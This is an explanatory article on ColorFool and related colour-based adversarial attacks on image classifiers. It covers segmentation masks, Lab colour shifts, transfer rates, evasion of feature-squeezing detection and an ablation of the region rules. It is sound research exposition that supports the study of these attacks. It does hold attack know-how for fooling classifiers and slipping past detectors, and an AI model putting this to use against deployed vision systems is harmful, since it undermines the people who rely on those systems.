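# Semantic segmentation as a constraint on adversarial image edits

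## Adversarial images, region masks and the measures of success and stealth

An adversarial image is an image altered so that a classifier (a program that picks one label for an image from a fixed list) gives it a different label from the original. People should still recognise what the altered image shows. Many attacks spread faint noise over the pixels. Others change colours, often by a lot, which can make the image look implausible. A wall can take almost any colour, but a green face or a purple river looks wrong. Semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a named class such as sky, person or wall, can help attackers avoid this. The attacker segments the image first, then decides which colours may change in each region and by how much.

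*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) presents an attack of this kind, and several later colour attacks also treat parts of an image differently. Despite its similar name, *EdgeFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses no semantic segmentation and changes only fine image detail. How much the regions add to an attack depends heavily on what one counts as success and stealth, which differs among researchers in this area.

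### Bounded and unrestricted changes

Let $z$ be the list of differences between the original image and the altered one, taken channel by channel at every pixel. A norm reduces $z$ to one number. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the three norms that attacks commonly use. $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max|z_i|$, so an attack with an $L_\infty$ limit may change every pixel, but none of them by much. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. A norm-bounded attack sets an upper limit on one of these norms and searches within that limit for an edit that changes the label.

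In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on a classifier trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Repainting a wall, by contrast, can easily change pixel values by 50 steps or more. Most colour attacks are therefore unrestricted, meaning that they have no norm limit on pixel changes but must produce a natural-looking image.

One reason to drop the limit is that people normally see an adversarial image without the original for comparison, as Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) point out in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*. The image therefore only has to look unsuspicious, not indistinguishable from the original. Another reason is that image filters and specially trained classifiers are fairly effective against small bounded noise.

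"Look natural" is vague, though, and Fazlija and colleagues found the literature imprecise on the point. Their own definition starts from an image that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. The altered version qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. People would still give it the same label.
2. The classifier gives it a different one.
3. People's average rating of how modified it looks stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average rating for unaltered images from the same source.

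The last condition replaces the norm. It also compares the image with its source rather than with an ideal photograph, which matters for a collection like ImageNet (a standard set of photographs in 1,000 object classes), where many of the originals are old, small and oddly lit.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients, which measure how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a norm-bounded white-box attack, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, then clips the image back into the permitted neighbourhood of the original. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. The label alone is enough for a simple random search over colours, in which the attacker submits an altered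 image, reads the label and tries again.

The seen classifier is the one the attacker uses to craft an adversarial image, and an unseen classifier is any other classifier the image is then tested on. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that change a classifier's prediction, and transfer is the success rate on an unseen classifier. Success rates on seen and unseen classifiers can differ greatly. In the ColorFool experiments, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues crafted BIM images against ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and changed its prediction on every image in a set of scene photographs. The same images changed the prediction of AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, in 7.3% of cases. They suggest this is because BIM overfits to the parameters of the classifier it attacks, which random colour changes cannot do to the same degree.

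### Region masks

A segmentation model outputs a class for each pixel, and from that output one can read off a region mask: a grid of zeros and ones, as wide and as high as the image, with ones at the pixels that belong to one region. Let $x$ be the original image, $e$ an edited version of it and $M$ the mask. The combined image is

$$x' = M \odot e + (1 - M) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Suppose $e$ is the same photograph with all its colours altered and $M$ marks the wall. At a wall pixel $M = 1$, so the second term vanishes and the edited colour goes in. At a pixel on somebody's face $M = 0$ and the original colour survives exactly. With several regions, each with its own edit $e_k$ and mask $M_k$, the formula becomes $x' = \sum_k M_k \odot e_k$, provided that every pixel belongs to exactly one region. ColorFool assembles its images from regions in this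 second way.

The quality of the masks is limited by the segmentation model, which can assign only the classes labelled in its training data. ColorFool's model was trained on ADE20K, a dataset built at MIT. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020) reports that the dataset has about 25,000 images and almost 2,700 classes, with every pixel labelled by a single expert to avoid inconsistencies between annotators. Most of those classes are rare. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) describes the accompanying benchmark, which keeps the 150 classes that fill the most pixels. These classes cover 92.75% of all annotated pixels, with 60.92% in "stuff" classes (extended material such as sky) and 31.83% in classes of discrete objects.

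Roughly 7% of the pixels therefore show something outside the list, but the model still gives each of them one of its 150 labels. Any misplaced boundary or wrong label carries over into the mask. If the model labels a patch of skin as curtain, for example, the edit can change the skin's colour as freely as it would a curtain's. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that ColorFool's acceptability (how plausible or fit to share people judge an altered image to be) depends strongly on the quality of the segmentation.

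### One pixel in HSV and Lab

Image files usually store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), which makes it inconvenient to change colour without changing brightness. Colour attacks therefore convert the image to another colour space, change the colour there, and convert back.

HSV stands for hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on a colour wheel, running from 0 to 1 through red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta and back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of the colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue amounts. The Lab colour space has one lightness channel, L, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and two colour channels, a and b. The a channel runs from −128 (green) to +127 (red), and the b channel from −128 (blue) to +127 (yellow). Lab's designers intended equal distances in the space to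 look like roughly equal differences in colour.

Here is a dull green pixel, such as one might find in a hedge, before and after a shift of one third of the way round the colour wheel (the Lab figures assume the common sRGB standard and the usual daylight white):

| Pixel | RGB | HSV | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51, 102, 51 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.40 | 39, −29, 24 |
| Hue shifted by one third | 51, 51, 102 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.40 | 24, 15, −30 |

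The green has become blue, and the largest single change is 51 steps, more than twelve times the 4-step limit mentioned above. Value is unchanged because it records only the largest channel, but lightness has dropped from 39 to 24 because L gives green far more weight than blue. So an attack that holds value fixed can still visibly darken or brighten parts of a picture. ColorFool avoids this by working in Lab and leaving L unchanged.

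### The uniform HSV shift

The simplest unrestricted colour attack makes this kind of shift to the whole image at once. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, start from the psychological finding that people categorise objects by shape more than by colour. If hue and saturation change while value stays put, they reason, the object's structure survives and people will still recognise it. The attack adds one number $\delta_H$ to the hue of every pixel and one number $\delta_S$ to the saturation of every pixel:

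$$x'_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x'_V = x_V$$

Hue wraps round because the colour wheel is a circle, and saturation stops at its limits. Using the same offsets everywhere keeps the result smooth and avoids the visible noise that separate random offsets for each pixel would produce.

The attacker then searches at random for up to $N = 1000$ trials. On trial $i$, counting from 0, the attacker draws a hue offset between 0 and 1 and a saturation offset between $-i/N$ and $+i/N$. The first trial changes only hue, and by trial 500 the saturation offset may reach half the scale in either direction. The search stops at the first image that changes the label. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the interval gradually because large saturation changes make an image grey or garish, and they want the smallest change that works. Random search does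 not guarantee finding the smallest change, but it tends to find a small one when an early trial succeeds. The attack needs only the classifier's predicted label.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten object classes, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. It succeeded on the first trial for more than 14% of the images. A network trained to be robust to small bounded noise did only slightly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on data that included colour-shifted images kept 69.1% accuracy under attack.

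Later papers call this attack SemanticAdv or SAE, which can be confusing because it involves no semantic segmentation. "Semantic" means only that the object keeps its meaning, and "uniform HSV shift" is a more descriptive name. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, who re-implemented the attack to compare it with ColorFool, describe both offsets as random values between 0 and 1 and omit the widening interval. The EdgeFool experiments used a version based on Hosseini and Poovendran's own code, so the interval may be missing only from the written description.

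An attack that changes colours everywhere by the same amount is a useful baseline because it ignores regions, shifting a face along with the wall behind it. If region masks help people accept an image, masked edits should be accepted more often than edits from this attack.

### Three meanings of stealth

Calling an attack stealthy can mean that the change is numerically small, that automatic detectors miss it, or that people accept the image. Norms measure the size of the change, and the hedge pixel shows why they are of little use for colour attacks.

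The usual test for automatic detection is feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues. The defender runs the classifier on an image and on a simplified copy. The copy may have fewer colour levels, or it may have passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The two sets of class probabilities should nearly agree for an ordinary photograph. Simplifying an adversarial image tends to remove fragile noise, so the prediction reverts. The detector sums the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if the probabilities for three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0, out of a possible 2.

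The ColorFool and EdgeFool experiments both set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the false-positive rate. Undetectability is the share of adversarial images that the detector fails to flag. Clean images score about 95% on this measure under a single filter, so that is the natural ceiling. ColorFool reports undetectability and adds JPEG compression to the list of filters, while EdgeFool reports detectability, which is one minus undetectability. Both figures apply to attackers who ignore the detector. Xu and colleagues found that their method makes attacks considerably harder for someone who knows about it, but they could not guarantee that such an attacker would fail.

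How an image looks has little to do with whether it evades the detector. In the EdgeFool experiments, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues included P-FGSM, a norm-bounded attack whose images they describe as looking similar to the originals. When the attacks targeted ResNet50 on scene photographs, a 3 × 3 median filter exposed 96% of the P-FGSM images and 12% of those from the uniform HSV shift, whose colours they call severely distorted. The uniform shift is harder to detect this way because a median filter removes pixels that differ from their neighbours, and the shift changes neighbouring pixels together.

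Many authors use NIMA (Neural Image Assessment) as a stand-in for human judges. Talebi and Milanfar (2017) replaced the last layer of image classifiers with ten outputs and trained the modified networks to predict the distribution of human ratings for a photograph on a ten-point scale. The reported score is the mean of that predicted distribution. The ColorFool experiments used a version trained on AVA, a collection of about 255,000 photographs from online contests, each rated by about 200 people on average. *AesDistill* (2026) still includes AVA-trained NIMA among its twelve aesthetic measures.

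NIMA estimates, without seeing the original, how attractive contest voters would find a picture. It does not measure whether the colours are true to the scene, whether anyone would suspect tampering, or whether the owner would be happy to post the result. Its scale is also hard to interpret, since AVA ratings cluster around 5.5 and a network trained on them mostly predicts values close to that. On the scene photographs, ColorFool reports a mean of 5.02 for clean images and 5.05 or 5.06 for the uniform HSV shift, so the distorted colours score very slightly better. On ImageNet the order reverses, with 5.23 for clean images and about 4.80 for shifted ones. The paper also reports a typical standard deviation of 4.4, which is almost the largest a ten-point scale allows and is probably a mistake. Small differences in NIMA should carry little weight.

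Attacks appear much less stealthy when people are asked to judge the images directly. Fazlija and colleagues tested the uniform HSV shift on 74 participants screened for colour vision and understanding of the task. Each rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered ImageNet photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and did not necessarily see both versions of a picture. Unaltered images averaged 0.92 and shifted ones −1.06, a gap about ten times the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers had derived from their data. All six attacks in the study failed the test, and the two other colour attacks scored lower than the uniform shift. The attacks may have needed stronger colour changes than they would against an ordinary classifier, because the target was a hardened ResNet50 that the uniform shift fooled on only 14.2% of images.

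The same study compared its ratings with automatic image-quality measures and found that the rankings were nearly reversed. The attack that people rated least real had the best combined automatic score. The measures did not include NIMA, so this result gives reason to doubt NIMA but does not directly refute it. An image that looks modified may also still be acceptable. A holiday picture with an obvious vintage filter would score badly on the realness scale, but its owner might be happy to share it.

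### Privacy and the shared test material

Work on adversarial images usually treats the attacker as a threat, such as to driverless cars or medical diagnosis. With colour edits, the attacker can also be the owner of a photograph, who wants to share it without letting software work out where they were. The MediaEval 2018 Pixel Privacy Challenge, a research competition, addressed this problem for scene recognition. Owners rarely know which classifier a website runs, so transfer to unseen classifiers matters more to them than success on a seen one. They will also only post an image that they find acceptable.

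The competition supplied half of the test material that ColorFool and EdgeFool share. It marked 60 of the 365 scene classes in the Places365 dataset as privacy-sensitive. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) describes the remaining 305 as non-private. The privacy-sensitive subset, Private-Places365, contains 3,000 photographs, 50 for each class. The BIM, median-filter and NIMA figures above are also based on these photographs. The other half of the shared material is 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three drawn at random from the validation images of each of the 1,000 object classes. The ColorFool experiments also used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

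Both teams attacked the same three classifiers: ResNet50, its 18-layer relative ResNet18, and AlexNet. The choice makes it possible to compare transfer between two similar networks with transfer to a quite different one. The accuracies on clean images, from the ColorFool experiments, are lower than a newcomer might expect:

| Classifier | Private-Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 55.4% | 72.6% |
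| ResNet18 | 52.7% | 64.9% |
| AlexNet | 46.6% | 51.7% |

These figures affect how to read a success rate. ColorFool counts any change from the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. ResNet50 mislabels almost half of the scene photographs before any edit, and an edit that changes one wrong label to another, or even to the correct one, counts as a success. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such cases by using only images that the classifier initially labels correctly. ImageNet also devotes 130 of its 1,000 classes to dog breeds, so changing a label from one terrier breed to another counts as much as changing it from a terrier to a lorry.

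## How ColorFool divides an image and changes its colours

ColorFool is a random search, like the uniform HSV shift, and needs only a label from the classifier. Unlike that shift, its colour changes depend on what each pixel shows. The attacker segments the photograph once, shifts the colours of each region by a random amount, and submits the result to the classifier. If the label has not changed, the attacker goes back to the original photograph and tries new shifts, which tend to get larger with each trial. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compare the information that eleven attacks use, and ColorFool is the only one that uses information about the objects in the scene.

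In the ColorFool paper, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues aimed for changes that are smooth over large areas, because they expected these to transfer to unseen classifiers and to survive filters that remove fine noise. They also wanted the attack to work at a photograph's native size, so ColorFool returns an image with the same dimensions as the original. Classifiers typically take a small square copy as input, often 224 × 224 pixels, and an attack that edits only that copy leaves the owner with an image not much larger than a thumbnail.

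### From 150 classes to four sensitive regions

The segmentation model is a pyramid-pooling network built on ResNet50. It first turns the image into a grid of features, numbers that describe local patterns. It then averages the features over blocks of several sizes, from small patches up to the whole picture, and attaches these averages to every position before assigning a class. The averages provide context, because a plain blue patch could be sky, water or a painted wall, and the rest of the scene usually makes clear which.

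The segmentation model is separate from the classifier under attack, so ColorFool remains a black-box attack. However, the attacker needs a second trained network, as Baia (2023) notes in a thesis on adversarial attacks.

The model gives each pixel one of the 150 ADE20K benchmark classes, and ColorFool then sorts the classes into four sensitive regions and everything else:

- Person
- Vegetation, such as grass and trees
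- Water, such as sea, rivers, lakes, waterfalls and swimming pools
- Sky

Walls and curtains are the paper's examples of non-sensitive regions, whose colours can change freely and still look natural. The formulas treat all the vegetation in a picture as one region, so a lawn and the trees behind it get the same colour shift.

### The permitted shifts

ColorFool converts the image to Lab and leaves the lightness channel, L, unchanged. For each region, it draws one random shift for the a channel (green to red) and one for the b channel (blue to yellow), within limits set by the region rules. Let $l_a$ and $u_a$ be the lowest and highest a values in the region before the attack, and $l_b$ and $u_b$ the lowest and highest b values.

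| Region | Permitted shift in a | Permitted shift in b | Resulting colours at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Vegetation | $-128 - l_a$ to $-u_a$ | $-l_b$ to $127 - u_b$ | a zero or negative, b zero or positive |
| Water | $-128 - l_a$ to $-u_a$ | $-128 - l_b$ to $-u_b$ | a and b zero or negative |
| Sky | $-128 - l_a$ to $-u_a$ | $-128 - l_b$ to $-u_b$ | a and b zero or negative |
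| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

If a hedge's a values run from −30 to −5 and its b values from 10 to 40, the a shift can range from −128 + 30 = −98 to 5, and the b shift from −10 to 127 − 40 = 87. An a shift of −98 would move the greenest pixel from −30 to −128, the end of the channel, and a shift of 5 would move the least green pixel from −5 to 0, the border between green and red. The b limits work in the same way, so any permitted shift keeps the whole hedge between green and yellow.

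These ranges, which Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call "natural-color ranges", are very broad. The vegetation rule allows a quarter of the colour plane, from neutral grey to the most vivid green a screen can show (a about −86, b about 83). It restricts hue but hardly limits colourfulness, so a grey-green sage bush could become vivid green.

The quarter for water and sky is centred closer to cyan than to blue, so the rules pull a deep blue sea towards turquoise. A pale sky blue (135, 206, 235 in RGB) falls within the quarter, with an a value of −15 and a b value of −21 in Lab. Deeper blues fall outside it because their a values are positive. The dark blue that the hedge pixel turned into under the hue shift had an a value of 15, and the purest blue on a standard screen has one of about 79.

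### Trial by trial

What keeps most changes moderate is a scaling factor. On trial $n$ of at most $N$, ColorFool multiplies every draw by $n/N$. Write $d^a_k$ and $d^b_k$ for the two draws for region $k$, and $M_k$ for its mask. The image that goes to the classifier is

$$x' = Q\Big(\gamma^{-1}\Big(\gamma(x) + \frac{n}{N}\sum_k M_k \odot (0,\ d^a_k,\ d^b_k)\Big)\Big)$$

$\gamma$ converts RGB to Lab, and $\gamma^{-1}$ converts back. The zero in the bracket leaves the lightness unchanged. $Q$ turns the results into valid pixel values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

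Suppose $N$ is 1,000 and the draw for the hedge on trial 100 is (−40, 60). The scaling factor is 0.1, so every pixel in the hedge moves by (−4, 6). The pixel from the earlier table, with Lab values of 39, −29 and 24, moves to 39, −33 and 30. In RGB it goes from (51, 102, 51) to (45, 103, 40), a slightly yellower and more vivid green. The largest change is 11 steps, in the blue channel. A leaf that was yellower than its neighbour is still yellower by the same amount in Lab, and the shading has not changed, so the hedge keeps its texture.

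If the label has changed, the attack stops and returns this image. Otherwise the attacker draws again for trial 101. Each trial starts from the original photograph, and a failed attempt does not affect the next draw. The attack accepts the first image that changes the label without checking how it looks, so the image's plausibility depends entirely on the region rules and on the attack succeeding early.

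The scaling is stricter than in the uniform HSV shift because ColorFool starts with small shifts in both colour channels, while the HSV shift starts small only in saturation. If the draws for a non-sensitive region are uniform, their average size is 64 in each channel, so the average size of the shift is 0.6 on trial 10, 6.4 on trial 100 and 64 on the last trial.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues do not give a value of $N$ for ColorFool; the paper's limit of 1,000 trials applies to the uniform HSV shift. This makes the attack harder to reproduce, because $N$ sets both the maximum number of queries and how quickly the colours get stronger. With $N$ at 500, the hedge's colour would have shifted by (−8, 12) on trial 100. A larger $N$ allows more attempts with mild colours before strong ones, but an image that needs a strong change will also need more queries.

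*Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks and calls an attack decision-based if it needs only the classifier's final label. ColorFool fits that definition, but the survey puts it in a separate "non-traditional" category because it recolours the image without regard to the norm of the change.

### When a shifted colour does not exist in RGB

The finished image can differ in lightness from the original even though ColorFool leaves L alone. Many Lab colours cannot be produced by any combination of red, green and blue between 0 and 255, so $Q$ has to replace them with valid ones. The usual way is to clip each channel at its limit, which can change the lightness.

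At full strength, the draw of (−40, 60) would take the hedge pixel to an a value of −69 and a b value of 84. RGB has no colour that vivid at such a low lightness, so the pixel is clipped to (0, 112, 0), with a at −47 and b at 45. It has therefore moved less than half the intended distance. Its lightness only rises from 39 to 41.

Lightness can change more on pale surfaces. A near-white wall with 241 in all three channels has a lightness of about 95. The rules allow a wall to shift by 100 in a and −100 in b, but the resulting colour needs more red and blue than the file can hold. Clipping gives (255, 161, 255), a bright pink that is visibly darker, with a lightness of about 78. Early trials mostly avoid this because their shifts are small.

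### One shift for the other regions, or one each

ColorFool's developers have described its treatment of non-sensitive regions in two different ways. In the formula that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published at CVPR in 2020, each sensitive region has its own pair of draws, but all the other regions share a single pair. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, which has two of the same authors, gives every non-sensitive region its own shift, and presents this as a summary of the existing attack, not as a new version.

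Whether the non-sensitive classes share one colour shift or get separate shifts makes a large difference in practice. In an image of a living room with ten non-sensitive classes and no people, plants, water or sky, a common shift means that the attacker draws two random numbers per trial and adds them to every pixel. ColorFool then shifts the whole image uniformly in Lab, and the segmentation has no effect. With separate shifts, the attacker draws twenty numbers, two for each class. The wall might turn green while the sofa turns purple, and the attacker can reach many more combinations of colours.

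Separate colour shifts also make accurate masks more important, because a segmentation error at any boundary in the room can become visible. If the sofa and carpet shared one shift, confusing them would not affect the result.

### Where the colour rules strain

The rules assume that vegetation is green or yellow and that water and sky are bluish. Many photographs don't fit these assumptions even before an adversarial edit.

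For an autumn maple with *a* values from 10 to 45, the permitted *a* shifts run from −138 to −45. All of these are negative, so every draw pushes the leaves towards green. Someone who sees only the altered picture might not mind, since green maples are common, but the rule has replaced the leaves' natural colour with another natural colour, or with something in between.

In the early trials, the maple's colour will nearly always be something in between. On trial 100 of 1,000, its a values fall by between 4.5 and 13.8, and the reddest leaf is still clearly red. Even the strongest permitted draw cannot bring that leaf's a value down to zero before trial 327. Scaled shifts are certain to keep a region within the permitted colours only if it started there, as the hedge did. If a region starts outside them, only a full-strength shift is guaranteed to bring it in.

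A sunset fades before it turns blue, and the parts that were already bluish become more intense. Suppose that the sky has a values from 5 to 30 and b values from −10 to 55. The mildest permitted draw is (−30, −55). At half strength, this moves the most orange part of the sky from (30, 55) to (15, 27.5), which has the same hue but is half as colourful. At full strength, that part becomes grey, and a bluer part at (5, −10) moves to (−25, −65), a strong blue. A muddy brown river would change in much the same way.

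Some regions have no permitted shift. The lower limit for a is $-128 - l_a$ and the upper limit is $-u_a$, so the range is empty whenever $u_a - l_a$ exceeds 128. For example, the mask for a flowering shrub could include vivid green leaves at −60 and scarlet flowers at 70, which would make the lower limit −68 and the upper limit −70. The range for b is also empty if the region's b values span more than 127 for vegetation, or 128 for water and sky. A sky that runs from deep blue overhead to bright yellow around the sun can have a span close to 128.

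The published description does not cover this case. A programmer could leave the region unchanged, swap the two limits or let the program fail, and each choice would give different images.

Portraits are also difficult to attack, because ColorFool never changes a person's colours and can alter only what surrounds them. In a close-up where the person mask covers the whole frame, every trial submits the original image again and the attack cannot succeed. Usually, though, some background is visible. In the paper's opening example, the classifier labels a photograph of a person as "suit". ColorFool changes only the colours around the person, and the label becomes "racket".

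### What a segmentation error does

How natural the result looks depends heavily on the segmentation, as Baia also notes, because the algorithm has no other information about what the picture shows. Some types of segmentation error make the result look less natural than others do.

The most damaging error is labelling a sensitive pixel as non-sensitive, such as mistaking skin for a curtain. The reverse error, such as mistaking part of a wall for a person, does less harm because that part keeps its original colour. It can still look strange, because it leaves a patch of the old colour on a recoloured wall.

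Confusing two sensitive regions is an intermediate case. If the model labels the hedge as water, the permitted b shifts run from −138 to −40 instead of −10 to 87, so every draw pushes the hedge away from yellow and towards blue. Confusing sky with water matters less because both follow the same rules, although they still receive different draws.

A few mislabelled pixels can also affect a whole region, because the limits depend on the region's most extreme values. Suppose that the hedge mask includes the edge of a red car, with an a value of 60. The permitted range for the a shift shrinks from between −98 and 5 to between −98 and −60. At full strength, every leaf in the hedge now shifts towards green by at least 60.

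Sky between branches has a similar effect and is probably much more common. If the mask includes a patch of the pale sky blue mentioned earlier, with b at −21, the lower limit for the b shift rises from −10 to 21. Every permitted shift then makes the hedge yellower, and the patch of sky shifts by the same amount. Using, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the lowest and highest values would make the limits less sensitive to stray pixels, but it would weaken the guarantee that every pixel ends up in the permitted range.

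Misplaced boundaries are harder to avoid than wrong labels. Segmentation networks of this type usually label a grid several times coarser than the image and then enlarge the result, so hair, twigs and railings can easily end up on the wrong side of a boundary. If a person's mask is slightly too large, a thin outline of the old background colour surrounds them, and if it is too small, the new background colour spills onto their hair or shoulders.

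Suppose the mask cuts through the hedge, so that one side moves by (−4, 6) and the other stays as it was. Two leaves that were the same colour are now $\sqrt{4^2 + 6^2} \approx 7.2$ units apart in Lab. At full strength, the same draw would put them 72 units apart before clipping. This jump in colour is least visible where the mask boundary follows a real edge in the photograph, since people already expect the colour to change there. Across a smooth surface, it creates an edge that was not in the scene.

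Blurring the masks would soften these jumps. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 would receive half the shift, so the colour would change gradually over several pixels. Blurring would also add a faint halo along boundaries that were already correct. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues define their masks as strictly zero or one and describe no smoothing.

These errors do not necessarily make the attack less successful. When a face is mislabelled, the attacker has more pixels to recolour, and the classifier may well respond to the change. The search counts an image as a success whether the classifier was fooled by a green face or a repainted wall.

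### Why these four classes

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues chose person, sky, vegetation and water because they expected unusual colours there to attract a viewer's attention. To support this, they cite three papers on colourisation, the task of adding colour to greyscale pictures: *Colorization Using Optimization* by Levin, Lischinski and Weiss (2004), *Automatic Image Colorization via Multimodal Predictions* by Charpiat, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2008), and *Colorful Image Colorization* by Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016). They report no perception experiment of their own. They say the colour ranges come from colours that people recommended for greyscale objects.

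Colourisation research is a reasonable place to look for typical colours. A system that colours old photographs has to account for the fact that grass is usually green, while a curtain could be almost any colour. But knowing an object's typical colour is different from knowing how people react when the colour is wrong. People might recommend blue for the sky and still accept orange, grey or violet, because they have seen skies of all these colours. They might be much less willing to accept unusual skin colours. Research on how people remember colours addresses this question more directly than colourisation research does.

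The person rule is the easiest to defend, but it is stricter than its justification requires. The paper gives human skin as its example of a colour with a narrow natural range, yet the rule protects everything inside the person mask, which normally includes clothes. ColorFool therefore cannot change the colour of a coat someone is wearing, even though a coat could plausibly be almost any colour.

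ColorFool does not treat animals or food as sensitive regions, although a blue dog or a purple loaf of bread would surely attract attention. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* sorts ImageNet's 1,000 labels into eleven groups, and the five animal groups account for 398 labels. Vehicles, devices, furniture and containers make up much of the rest, and these are non-sensitive too. In most ImageNet photographs, then, the object to be classified can take any colour, while the region rules protect any lawn, sky or people in the picture.

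## ColorFool with and without its region rules

In the ColorFool paper, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran the attack without its region rules, which is the most direct way to measure what the rules contribute. They tested this reduced version, which they call ColorFool-r, on the same photographs and classifiers as the full attack.

### What ColorFool-r leaves out

The main paper defines ColorFool-r as a modification in which "no priors are considered for the semantic regions". The priors are presumably the region rules, so ColorFool-r can turn a face green or a river red. It is unclear from this definition whether ColorFool-r still uses the masks.

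If ColorFool-r, the version without region rules, treats every region as non-sensitive, the effect of its masks depends on which of the two published descriptions of ColorFool applies. The ColorFool paper describes one shift shared by all non-sensitive regions, in which case every pixel moves by the same amount in Lab colour space and the masks have no effect. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues later described a separate shift for each region, in which case ColorFool-r still recolours a wall and a sofa separately but gives no special treatment to people, plants, water or sky.

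If ColorFool-r shifts the whole image uniformly, comparing it with ColorFool measures the combined effect of the masks and the rules. If it still shifts each region separately, the comparison measures only the effect of the rules, not that of the masks.

### Success and transfer

The table gives success rates on the seen classifier and the average of the six transfer rates. Each of the three classifiers is the seen one in turn, and the attack is then tested on the other two. The averages are calculated from the individual rates in the ColorFool paper.

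| Dataset | Attack | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | AlexNet | Mean transfer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ColorFool-r | 94.8% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 33.8% |
| | ColorFool | 91.7% | 93.4% | 99.5% | 32.8% |
| | Uniform HSV shift | 88.9% | 93.1% | 99.4% | 54.6% |
| Private-Places365 | ColorFool-r | 96.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 32.6% |
| | ColorFool | 95.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 31.6% |
| | Uniform HSV shift | 93.6% | 95.4% | 99.0% | 56.0% |
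| CIFAR-10 | ColorFool-r | 95.6% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 35.6% |
| | ColorFool | 97.5% | 97.1% | 100% | 35.3% |
| | Uniform HSV shift | 86.3% | 89.8% | 99.3% | 42.1% |

On ImageNet, the rules lower ColorFool's success rate by 3.1 percentage points against ResNet50, 2.0 against ResNet18 and 0.3 against AlexNet. With 3,000 photographs, that is about 93, 60 and 9 additional failures. The differences for the two ResNets are more than three times the sampling error of roughly 0.6 points, so they are probably real. They are also expected, because a photograph made up mostly of people gives ColorFool little to recolour, while ColorFool-r can change all of it. The drop is largest for ResNet50, the most accurate classifier, perhaps because it takes stronger changes to fool and the rules allow fewer of them.

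On the scene photographs, the rules make almost no difference to the attack's success on the seen classifier. This may be because fewer of these pictures depend on people or vegetation, but the paper does not break the results down by region.

The region rules change transfer by about one point on both ImageNet and Private-Places365. Across all three datasets, ColorFool-r transfers better in 13 of the 18 pairings of a seen and an unseen classifier, and ColorFool in the other five. The largest gap is 3.7 points, for ImageNet images crafted against ResNet18 and tested on AlexNet.

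Both versions transfer far better than the norm-bounded attacks in the same experiments. On ImageNet, the calculated average is 10.5% for BIM and 17.5% for TI-BIM, a variant designed to transfer better. ColorFool-r, which has no region rules, reaches 33.8%, so the advantage over these attacks comes from recolouring the image rather than from protecting faces or keeping grass green.

Both ColorFool versions search randomly, so some of the small differences could be due to chance. To test this, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran ColorFool 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50 as the target. For photographs on which the attack always succeeded, the typical number of trials was low and varied little. Most runs on a given photograph also ended in the same wrong class. The effects of chance should therefore mostly average out over thousands of photographs, although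 the researchers did not repeat the test for ColorFool-r.

### Why the uniform HSV shift transfers better

The uniform HSV shift transfers better than ColorFool in 17 of the 18 pairings, and their averages on ImageNet differ by 21.8 points. The ColorFool abstract claims better transferability than all five rival attacks, though the paper later acknowledges that the uniform shift transfers better.

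The ColorFool paper attributes the gap to the HSV shift making large colour changes across the whole image, including regions that are informative for the classifier but that ColorFool protects because people would notice changes there. But in the paper's ablation on ImageNet, ColorFool-r, which protects no regions, still trails the HSV shift by 20.9 points, about 95% of the full gap. The region rules can therefore account for only about one point of the difference. The proportion is similar on the other two datasets.

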